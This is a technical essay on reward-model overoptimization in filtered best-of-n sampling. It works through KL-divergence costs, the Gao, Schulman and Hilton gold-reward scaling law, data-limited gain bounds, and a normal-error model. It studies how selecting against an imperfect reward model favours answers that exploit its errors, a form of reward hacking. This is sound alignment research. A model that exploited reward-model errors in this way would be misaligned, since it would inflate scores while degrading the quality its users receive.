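# Reward-model overoptimization as the candidate pool grows in filtered best-of-n

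## Filtered best-of-n and the size of its candidate pool

Filtered best-of-n gets a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A program draws many answers to one prompt, discards those that fail a set of fixed checks, and returns the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. If too few answers pass, the program can draw more, using extra computation to make up for strict checks. However, the reward model only estimates quality, so drawing more answers also produces more that it scores wrongly.

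Without the checks, the procedure is plain best-of-n, which draws n answers, scores them and keeps the top one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgements, Lambert distinguishes it from rejection sampling, which generates and scores answers in the same way but then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones. Best-of-n runs when a user asks a question and does not change the model. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

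### From a prompt to one answer

Suppose an office manager asks a model for an invitation to a colleague's retirement lunch on 14 March, in at most sixty words. The model writes eight drafts. One filter counts the words and a second looks for the string "14 March". Three drafts run too long and two others omit the date, which leaves three. A reward model scores these three 2.1, 1.6 and 0.4, and the program returns the draft that scored 2.1.

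Both checks are hard filters, meaning pass-or-fail tests that remove an answer regardless of its reward score. A hard filter can be a word counter, a set of unit tests for code, or a second learned model with a cut-off. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a version that filters with a safety classifier and abstains when no answer passes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (2026) studies the same design in a robot controller, which keeps only the candidate actions that a verifier predicts to be safe and takes the one with the highest predicted task score. A filter can also produce a false pass, which is an accepted answer that violates what the filter is meant to check. For example, a draft that mentions 14 March as the day the office is closed would satisfy the string check.

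The reward model is usually a language model with an additional output that produces a single number. Its developers train it to predict which of two answers to the same prompt a person will prefer. Its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for a judgement that nobody has time to make on every draft. The true quality of each invitation is what the manager would think of it after reading all eight. Experiments need a measurable substitute for true quality, called the gold reward, which may come from a larger reward model, a known correct answer or an accurate simulator.

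Adding another answer that passes the filter can never lower the winner's proxy reward, because the new answer wins only if it scores higher. It can, however, lower the winner's gold reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that gold reward can rise at first and then fall as n grows. Overoptimization is this fall in gold reward while proxy reward keeps rising. If both are still rising, a widening gap between them is not yet overoptimization.

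### How many answers survive

Let N be the size of the candidate pool, the number of answers the program draws for one prompt before any filtering. Let p, the acceptance probability, be the chance that a single answer passes every filter, and let m be the number of survivors, which averages pN. In the running example, N is 1,600 and p is 1%, so m averages 16. If the draws are independent, m has a standard deviation of about 4, so most pools of 1,600 contain between 8 and 24 passing answers.

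An answer must pass every filter, so p shrinks quickly as filters accumulate. If three independent checks each pass 20% of answers, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of answers pass all three. Real checks are rarely independent. p stays at 20% if the same fifth of the answers passes all three, and it can drop far below 0.8% if the checks conflict, as a sixty-word limit and a demand for full travel directions would.

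The filter can also reject every answer in the pool. If each answer passes with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, this happens 37% of the time with a pool of 100 and about 5% of the time with a pool of 300. As a rule of thumb, a pool of 3/p answers keeps the risk near 5%.

| Acceptance probability p | Average survivors from 1,600 answers | Chance that none of the 1,600 passes | Pool needed for 16 survivors on average |
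|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | negligible | 160 |
| 1% | 16 | about 1 in 10 million | 1,600 |
| 0.8% | 12.8 | about 1 in 380,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 | about 1 in 5 | 16,000 |

A designer who tightens the filters has to choose how to set the pool size. With a fixed pool, N stays at 1,600 and the reward model has fewer surviving answers to rank; at p = 0.1% it often has one or none. With a scaled pool, the designer estimates p, picks a target m for the number of survivors, and sets N to m/p in advance. The average number of survivors then stays about the same as the pool grows, although any one prompt may yield more or fewer. Under a quota rule, the program keeps drawing until exactly m answers have passed. The reward model then always ranks the same number of answers, but the number of draws varies. For a quota of 16 at p = 1%, the program needs 1,600 draws on average, with a standard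 deviation of about 400.

These choices matter more when prompts differ in difficulty. A filter that passes 1% of answers on an average prompt may pass 0.1% on a hard one. A fixed or scaled pool of 1,600 will then contain no passing answers for about a fifth of such prompts, whereas the quota rule will draw about 16,000 answers for each of them. The hardest prompts therefore get either the weakest selection by the reward model or the largest pools, depending on how the pool size is set.

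### Filtering first or ranking first

The program could also score all 1,600 answers, sort them from highest to lowest, and check them in that order until one passes the filters. This gives the same result as filtering first, because every answer above the chosen one has failed the filters and every passing answer below it has a lower score. Among the eight invitations, suppose the two highest scores, 2.9 and 2.4, belong to a draft of ninety words and a draft without a date. The program rejects both and picks the draft that scored 2.1, as before.

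The two orders differ only in how much computation they need. Filtering first takes 1,600 runs of the filters and about 16 of the reward model. Ranking first takes 1,600 runs of the reward model and, if an answer's score is unrelated to its chance of passing, about 100 runs of the filters to find an answer that passes. Filtering first is better when the filters are fast, but ranking first may be better when they are slow, as with a long test suite.

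Filtered best-of-n differs from a system that checks only the top-ranked answer, which in the invitation example would reject the ninety-word draft and return nothing. With 1,600 answers, 1% passing and scores unrelated to passing, such a system would return nothing 99% of the time. Any answer it did return would have outscored all 1,599 others, whereas the winner under filtered best-of-n has to outscore only the other passing answers, of which there are about 15.

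A result on plain best-of-n shows how much this changes the scores. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that the best of n answers outscores one fresh answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1) if ties are negligible. This probability is 94.1% for the best of 16 survivors against a fresh passing answer, and 99.94% for the best of 1,600 unfiltered answers against a fresh unfiltered answer. The filtered winner scores well among passing answers, but it did not need a score in the top tenth of a percent of the reward model's range to be selected.

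### What the filter costs and what the ranking costs

The usual measure of selection strength is the KL divergence, which shows how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's own distribution. If π₀(y) is the probability that the model produces answer y, and π(y) is the probability that the whole procedure returns it, then the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the procedure returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is one nat when every returned answer is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as it was under the model.

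Take the filter alone. If the program returns the first answer that passes, failing answers have probability zero and each passing answer has probability π₀(y)/p, because the passing answers together held a share p of the probability and now hold all of it. The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is 1/p for every answer that can come out, so the average of its logarithm is

log(1/p).

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses this case to illustrate KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization is applied. Taking the first sample that lands in some subset gives a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. If that probability is 1%, the divergence is log 100, or 4.61 nats.

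Suppose exactly m candidates survive the filter and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. For a passing answer y, let Q(y) be the share of passing answers that score no higher than y. For y to win, it must be one of the m survivors, which can happen in m positions, and the other m − 1 must all score lower, which has probability Q(y)^(m−1). The ranking therefore makes y m·Q(y)^(m−1) times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single random draw from the passing answers. Gui and colleagues start from the same expression for plain best-of-n, with n in place of m.

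The logarithm of that factor is log m + (m − 1)·log Q(y), and what remains is to average it over the winners. For a random passing answer Q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner it is the largest of m such values, which has density m·u^(m−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/m. The ranking therefore costs

log m − (m − 1)/m.

For m = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, after rounding.

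Because the filter multiplies the probability of a passing answer by 1/p and the ranking multiplies it again by m·Q(y)^(m−1), the logarithms add. The whole procedure costs

log(1/p) + log m − (m − 1)/m,

which in the running example is 4.61 + 1.84 = 6.44 nats (the rounded parts differ from the sum by a hundredth). Unfiltered best-of-1,600 costs log 1,600 − 1,599/1,600 = 6.38 nats. The totals nearly coincide for a simple reason: m/p equals N, so both contain log N, and they differ only by 1/m − 1/N, about 0.06 nats.

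The sum is exact for the quota rule, under which the reward model always ranks m answers. The total for a fixed pool of 1,600 is slightly lower, at 6.38 nats, ignoring the one pool in ten million in which no answer passes. This follows from the argument about ranking first, by which filtering a fixed pool is the same as best-of-1,600 with every failing answer ranked below every passing one. The formula for best-of-n still applies because it does not depend on how the answers are ranked. The filter still accounts for 4.61 nats, and the choice among the survivors, whose number varies, accounts for the other 1.77.

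*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula for the ranking, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence, and that the true value can be much smaller when the same answer keeps recurring. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally probable answers, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. For long free-form answers the discrepancy is tiny. If no single answer has a probability above one in ten million, the paper's bound puts the error below 0.005 nats for 16 survivors at p = 1%, even after the filter has made each passing answer a hundred times as probable. If the filter leaves only a handful of distinct answers, however, the ranking adds less divergence than the formula suggests. The filter's own contribution,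 log(1/p), is exact in either case.

| Procedure | Cost of the filter | Cost of the ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, no filter | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Best of 1,600, no filter | 0 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| 1,600 answers, 1% pass, best of 16 | 4.61 | 1.84 | 6.44 |
| 16,000 answers, 1% pass, best of 160 | 4.61 | 4.08 | 8.69 |
| 16,000 answers, 0.1% pass, best of 16 | 6.91 | 1.84 | 8.74 |

All figures are in nats, and the filtered rows assume the quota rule, with the average number of draws in the first column. The last two rows have the same pool size and almost the same total, but the reward model contributes different amounts. If the pool grows tenfold and the filter doesn't change, the reward model ranks ten times as many answers and its contribution more than doubles. Its contribution stays the same if the pool grows tenfold only to compensate for a filter that is ten times as strict.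 We can therefore infer little about the pressure on the reward model from a pool's growth unless we know p.

In the running example, the total KL divergence is 6.44 nats, about the same as for an unfiltered best-of-1,600, but only 1.84 nats of it go toward raising the proxy reward. The total therefore doesn't show that the reward model is under the same optimization pressure in both cases. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods, because a change to a model's answers can be orthogonal to the reward signal and add divergence without raising either proxy or gold reward. A filter whose decisions were unrelated to both the reward score and quality would make this kind of change.

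Dropping the filter's 4.61 nats from the account would be equally hasty, because the filter keeps only 1 in 100 of the model's answers. An invitation that fits into sixty words may differ from an ordinary one in tone and layout as well as length, and a reward model trained on ordinary invitations may be less reliable on it. Whether that happens depends on the filter and the reward model, but the filter adds 4.61 nats of divergence either way.

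### Two ways for a high score to mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it, two of which require only selection by an imperfect score.

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in quality that occurs because selecting for a high noisy score partly selects for lucky noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. An answer with a very high proxy reward therefore probably has both high quality and a large error in its favour, so its quality will be predictably lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players by height alone. Its players will be less exceptional in skill than in height, though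 still better on average than players picked at random.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the link between score and quality breaks down among unusual, extreme answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers for which longer was better, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

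Under Manheim and Garrabrant's normal model, the regressional Goodhart effect alone makes the winner worse than its score indicates, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average. A fall in gold reward therefore needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues expect the extremal Goodhart effect to be mainly responsible for the declines they measured.

The winner in filtered best-of-n may be extreme in two ways. It may have an extreme proxy reward. If passing the filters is unrelated to the reward model's errors, how extreme that reward is depends only on the 16 answers that were ranked, and the 1,584 that failed have no effect. The winner may also be an unusual kind of answer, because it belongs to the 1% that pass. In that case, a stricter filter could make the reward model less reliable even if the number of survivors stays the same. A filter might also help, if it removes the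 answers that the reward model overrates most. The reward model's error could therefore depend on the number of survivors (m), the number of candidates (N) or something between the two.

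## The gold-reward experiment with up to 60,000 candidates

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of how gold reward changes with the number of ranked answers. They ranked up to 60,000 answers to a prompt without a filter and summarized the result in a two-coefficient formula that predicts how many answers a reward model can rank before gold reward starts to fall. In the running example, the designer of a filtered system could put either the 16 survivors or the 1,600 draws into this formula, and the two choices lead to opposite advice.

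### A larger reward model in place of people

Asking people to judge thousands of answers to every prompt would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score served as the gold reward. The prompts were ordinary written instructions, and the answers came from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and tested them on the other 10,000.

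The researchers shifted all scores so that the language model's average answer scored zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than an average answer.

A single pool of 60,000 answers to a prompt is enough to calculate the whole gold-reward curve from n = 1 to n = 60,000. Suppose L answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward. The answer in position i has the highest proxy reward in a subset of size n only if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 answers below it. This is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(L, n) possible subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by its fraction of the subsets and adding the results gives the expected gold reward of best-of-n.

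The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which raised the proxy reward to 0.90 and lowered the gold reward to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had the highest gold reward of all the winners listed, 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect measure of human preference.

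The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues warn that the method therefore gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model.

### A curve with a peak

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n they found that the gold reward R follows

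R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive coefficients that depend on the reward model. Multiplied out, this is αd − βd². The gain αd grows in proportion to the distance and the loss βd² grows with its square, so the gain dominates at first and the loss eventually overtakes it.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, where gold reward peaks, and putting this distance back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. Gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out, where the winner is no better than a single random answer. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

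Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new measurements agreed with the formula. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line predicted it poorly, and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They ranked up to 12,500 answers and, in some runs, reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. They also trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. When they ranked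 answers by the average of the five scores, gold reward still fell when the labels were noisy. It did not fall when they used the lowest of the five scores, or when they subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average. At least part of the decline therefore seems to come from errors that vary between training runs.

### How the coefficients change

For best-of-n, α and β change smoothly with the reward model's parameter count, roughly in line with its logarithm. β falls as the reward model grows. If α stayed the same, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and the peak's height.

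More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. On the test comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, a reward model trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, whereas training once on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

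The researchers also replaced the language model with one of 6 billion parameters. Its answers were better to begin with and gained less from the ranking, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward hardly changed. This is at most limited evidence that the coefficients depend only on the reward model and would stay the same if the answers it ranks changed, because the larger model was still answering the same prompts in its own way, without a check that removed 99% of its answers.

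Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone would slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it, as the next section proves. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Because β decreases as reward models get larger, they suggest that larger models are more robust.

This interpretation is looser than the formula because it relies on proxy reward rising in a straight line, and Gao and colleagues could not fit the proxy reward data well. The 2023 version keeps the interpretation of α but omits the passage about β. A reader of their online announcement objected that Goodhart effects need not separate so neatly. The author who replied agreed in part, writing that noise that meets the proof's assumptions can be separated out but the rest is "a bit blurry". A fitted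 β therefore measures how quickly gold reward bends downwards but gives little information about the cause.

### Sixteen survivors or 1,600 draws

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3, values invented for illustration. Gold reward peaks at d = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.78 nats and n of about 43. The peak height is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83.

| Answers ranked (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain αd | Loss βd² | Gold reward |
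|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 160 | 4.08 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 1,600 | 6.38 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.91 | 0.61 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.16 |

If n counts the 16 survivors, the running example has a gold reward of about 0.80 and has not quite reached the peak, so the designer should enlarge the pool to about 4,300, which would leave 43 survivors. The system is far past the peak if n counts all 1,600 draws, with a gold reward of about 0.61. In that case the designer should shrink the pool to 43, although at p = 1% a pool of that size contains no passing answer 65% of the time.

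The experiment supports neither calculation. Using 1,600 gives the right KL divergence for the whole procedure, but Gao and colleagues measured α and β for a ranking made entirely by a reward model. In the running example, most of the divergence comes from a word counter and a string check, which don't measure what the reward model measures or make the same errors. A ranking that combined the filter and the reward model would need its own α and β.

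The experiment's results show that equal KL divergence does not imply equal gold reward. The researchers also optimized the language model against the same proxies by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters instead of selecting among its answers. The gold reward then followed a different formula, d(α − β log d), and both its rise and its fall required more KL divergence than under best-of-n. Filtering candidates and then ranking them is a third procedure, so its gold-reward curve cannot be inferred from either of the other two.

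Using the 16 survivors as n would be exactly right if the filter's decisions were unrelated to both gold and proxy reward, as they would be if it rejected answers by tossing a coin. The survivors would then be a random sample of the model's answers with respect to the two scores, so the law would hold with n = 16 and the original coefficients.

Answers that pass a useful filter may have a higher average gold reward than the model's answers overall, which is the baseline the formula measures from. If their average is higher by 0.5 and nothing else changes, the best of 16 has a gold reward of 1.30 instead of 0.80. The reward model may also be more or less accurate on passing answers, which changes α and β. With β = 0.6, the best of 16 would have a gold reward of only 0.25, and gold reward would already have peaked at about 4 survivors. With β = 0.15, it would be 1.08, and the peak would be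 near 180,000 survivors. The peak moves this much because n grows exponentially with the square of d. A moderate error in β therefore makes the law nearly useless for choosing a pool size, but it affects predictions of gold reward at a given n much less.

### The missing fit for filtered answers

Fitting α and β to answers that have passed a filter would answer the question for that filter. Non-exhaustive searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no such fit.

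Several studies come close. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its gold reward is the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, had a similar error, so the exact shape seems hard to determine even without a filter. *RePO* (2025) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula and varies a filter, but that filter removes pairs from the training data, whereas a filter in best-of-n determines which finished answers compete. Moderate filtering improved the model and excessive filtering made it worse.

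Wachi and colleagues study filtered best-of-n, but they ask how often the winner is a false pass. In part of their analysis, they start from the distribution of passing answers and measure how strongly selection concentrates on some of them. Like the calculation with 16 survivors, this excludes the filter's 4.61 nats. They analyse the filter's mistakes separately.

The filtered curve may have a different shape. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection on problems with a checkable answer as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. The analysis gives four kinds of curve, including steady improvement and eventual decline, depending on the upper ends of the two score distributions. If scores are normally distributed, the curve can decline when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. By this account,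 a filter that removed the highest-scoring incorrect answers could turn a falling curve into a rising one, and adjusting α and β within a single formula would not describe both.

The amount of computation required is one likely reason for the gap. Ranking 60,000 survivors at p = 1% means generating 6 million answers to each prompt. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Getting that many survivors at p = 1% would take a hundred times as much generation, though not a hundred times as much scoring. A smaller experiment could still show whether gold reward peaks near 43 survivors, since a pool of 60,000 answers would leave about 600.

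### Training data as a limit on the gain

Gao and colleagues left open how the law depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the selection may spend, the achievable gain in gold reward is of the order of

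√min(log M, K).

While K is below log M, the gain from selection grows in proportion to √K, which agrees with the rising part of the earlier curve. Above log M, the data limit the gain, and further selection has no reliable basis.

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share of the stock admissible as an answer. The paper calls this share p, but it is written a below, because p already stands for the acceptance probability. The M comparisons between answers from the stock are the only information about quality. Under these assumptions no method of selection can gain more than

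σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2aM))).

The part with K holds for any selection that starts from a policy with no knowledge of the rewards. If the rewards are normally distributed, a selection with a KL divergence of K nats from that policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). For 16 answers this limit is 1.92σ, fairly close to the average gain of 1.77σ from picking the truly best answer.

The part with M comes from counting the answers that appear in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2aM are admissible for a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other answer. Even with perfect knowledge of those 2aM rewards, the best choice is the answer with the largest one, and the largest of k normal draws exceeds their mean by at most about σ√(2 log k).

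Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable choice of comparisons can come close to the limit. They take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which requires at most M comparisons and gives the complete order. They then select the highest-ranked admissible answer. If a√(2M) is at least 4, this guarantees a gain of the order of σ√min(K, log(a√(2M))). Because log √M is half of log M, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the limit when K and M are large. The order of growth is the same with noisy labels.

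To test the prediction, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts submitted to a public chatbot comparison site, with 300 pairs of answers for each. The largest proxy training set contained 300,000 comparisons and the smallest 600. For each trained proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, computed the gold reward of best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain across those values of n.

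This peak gain rose roughly linearly with √(log M). A linear fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation among ten proxies of the same size when labels were noiseless, and about 95 to 96% when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. The growth is very slow. The largest training set had 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but its √(log M) was only 40% larger.

The data firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but are less decisive between log M and √(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation in best-of-n and √(log M) explained 99.2%, and a statistical test did not favour either. The test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement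 may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

Neither the theory nor the fits prove that gold reward falls. A limit on the gain is compatible with a curve that rises to the limit and stays there, as it does in the theory. The theory's proxy reward is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so expected gold reward always equals expected proxy reward, and a larger K can't lower either. The fits use only the highest point of each curve, so they can't show a later decline. Gold reward declines only if the reward model has errors that selection can exploit, such as high scores for unfamiliar answers about which its training data contain no information. The evidence that trained reward models have such errors comes from measured curves like those of Gao and colleagues.

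### How many survivors the data can support

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(aM), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Since K is about log m − 1 when a reward model ranks m answers, m could then grow in proportion to M. Their guarantee supports growth only in proportion to √M. Four times as many comparisons would therefore support twice as many ranked answers under the guarantee and four times as many under the recommendation.

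The theory gives a much wider range for the number itself. With M = 300,000 and an invented admissible share of 1%, and leaving constant factors aside, the guarantee covers K up to log 7.7, or 2.05 nats, which is enough to rank about 20 answers. The limit is log 6,001, or 8.70 nats, which corresponds to about 16,000 answers. Ranking 16 survivors is within the guarantee, but ranking 1,600 falls between the guarantee and the limit, where the theory doesn't determine whether the data suffice.

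A filter, like the admissible set, restricts which answers the program may return. If the filter's decisions are independent of the gold rewards and of the comparisons, the two restrictions multiply, so only a share ap of the stock can be returned. The limit set by the data then falls from log(1 + 2aM) to log(1 + 2apM). When apM is large, the reduction is about log(1/p), the same 4.61 nats that the filter adds to the KL divergence. Requiring the data to support the ranking of m survivors after the filter is therefore nearly the same as requiring them to support the ranking of all N answers without it. The designer would have to compare the training data with the 1,600 draws, even though the reward model ranks only 16 answers.

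With the numbers above, a filter that passes 1% of candidates lowers the limit from 8.70 to 4.11 nats. Ranking 16 survivors takes 1.84 nats, which is still below the limit, but the guarantee no longer applies because ap√(2M) is now less than 4.

The analogy depends on the theory's assumption that the reward of one answer carries no information about the reward of another, so comparisons between failing answers don't help rank passing ones. Real reward models violate this assumption because they generalize. A model that has learned from ninety-word invitations that colleagues like a warm tone can apply this to a sixty-word invitation, so the useful part of its training data shrinks by much less than a factor of 100. Real filters also tend to be related to quality, whereas the theory makes admissibility independent of it. The acceptance probability therefore can't simply replace the admissible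 share in the formula.

Even so, if the filter is known before training, its designer can spend the labelling budget on comparisons between answers that pass. In the theory, this removes the log(1/p) penalty, because every comparison then involves answers that the program might return. At p = 1%, however, collecting each pair takes about 200 draws.

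## A worked model with normal errors and a filter

Without a measured curve for filtered answers, we can at least use a simple model to work out what decides between 16 and 1,600. Each answer has a quality X, which represents gold reward, and a reward-model error Z. X and Z are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy reward is S = X + Z. The filter scores each answer as F = X + W, where W is the filter's error and also has a standard deviation of 1. It passes the top 1% of answers by F.

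The figures for this model are original calculations, not published results. Most of the mathematics comes from plant breeders and psychologists, who have long selected in stages using imperfect scores. Robson (1964), in *Note on Repeated Selection in the Normal Case*, written in Cornell's plant-breeding department, treats the same setup, in which each stage selects on a new score equal to the true value X plus an error. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* describes the breeders' version of a hard filter, "independent culling levels", which keeps only individuals that meet a minimum requirement for every trait.

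### The best of m normal draws

When statisticians sort a sample by size, they call the sorted values its order statistics. The study of their averages goes back at least to 1902, when, as Harter (1961), in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, recounts, Karl Pearson solved a general version of a problem of Galton's about the average gap between neighbours in a ranked sample. Best-of-n needs only the largest value. Write e(m) for the average of the largest of m standard normal draws. Any of the m draws can be the largest, and the other m − 1 must then fall below it, so

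e(m) = m ∫ x Φ(x)^(m−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. This is a special case of the integral given in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It has no simple closed form for general m, which is why Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, published values to ten decimal places for samples of up to twenty. A computer now evaluates the integral in a fraction of a second.

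A short argument shows how slowly e(m) grows. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest draw is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times every draw, and each of those averages exp(t²/2). Because the exponential curves upwards, exp(t·e(m)) is no larger than the average of the left-hand side, so exp(t·e(m)) ≤ m·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives e(m) ≤ (log m)/t + t/2, and the best choice of t turns this into

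e(m) ≤ √(2 log m).

The bound is loose in small samples, but it has the right growth.

| Answers ranked (m) | Average largest draw e(m) | Bound √(2 log m) | Winner's average proxy reward | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 160 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
| 1,600 | 3.37 | 3.84 | 4.77 | 2.39 |
| 16,000 | 3.97 | 4.40 | 5.61 | 2.80 |

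The last two columns are for best-of-m with no filter. The proxy reward is the sum of two independent variables, each with variance 1, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winner's average proxy reward is √2·e(m). The winner's average quality is half of that.

### Why gold reward never turns down without a filter

The half comes from a symmetry. Suppose an answer has proxy reward c. Its quality and its error were drawn from the same distribution and add up to c, and nothing distinguishes one from the other, so each must average c/2. If their variances differ, they divide c in proportion to the variances:

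E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

To check this, we can write b for the fraction on the right and consider X − bS, the part of quality that the proxy reward leaves unexplained. Its covariance with S is Var(X) − b(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so X − bS averages zero whatever value S takes. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow limits.

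Because the fraction b is always positive, answers with a higher proxy reward have higher quality on average. Drawing more answers raises the winner's proxy reward, so it raises the winner's average gold reward too. A very noisy reward model only slows the rise. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the winner's quality would average 0.56 with 16 answers and 1.07 with 1,600.

Under the two-coefficient law d(α − βd), the equal-variance model has α between 0.92 and 0.95 over the range in the table, and β is close to zero. The proxy reward rises twice as fast as the true reward. Gao and colleagues interpret this kind of difference in slope as regressional Goodhart.

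Quality rises steadily on average, but individual winners vary. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) uses a formula from David and Galambos for the spread of one variable for the item that ranks first on another. By this formula, the quality of the candidate with the highest proxy reward out of 16 has a standard deviation of 0.80 around its mean of 1.25, so about 6% of winners are worse than an average answer. The winner is also often not the highest-quality candidate of the 16. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the same candidate has an even chance of ranking first on two scores if their correlation is about 0.83 for 16 candidates, or about 0.92 for 193. The correlation between proxy reward and quality is only 0.71 in this model. As the pool grows, the program becomes less likely to pick the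 best answer available, although the answer it picks is better on average.

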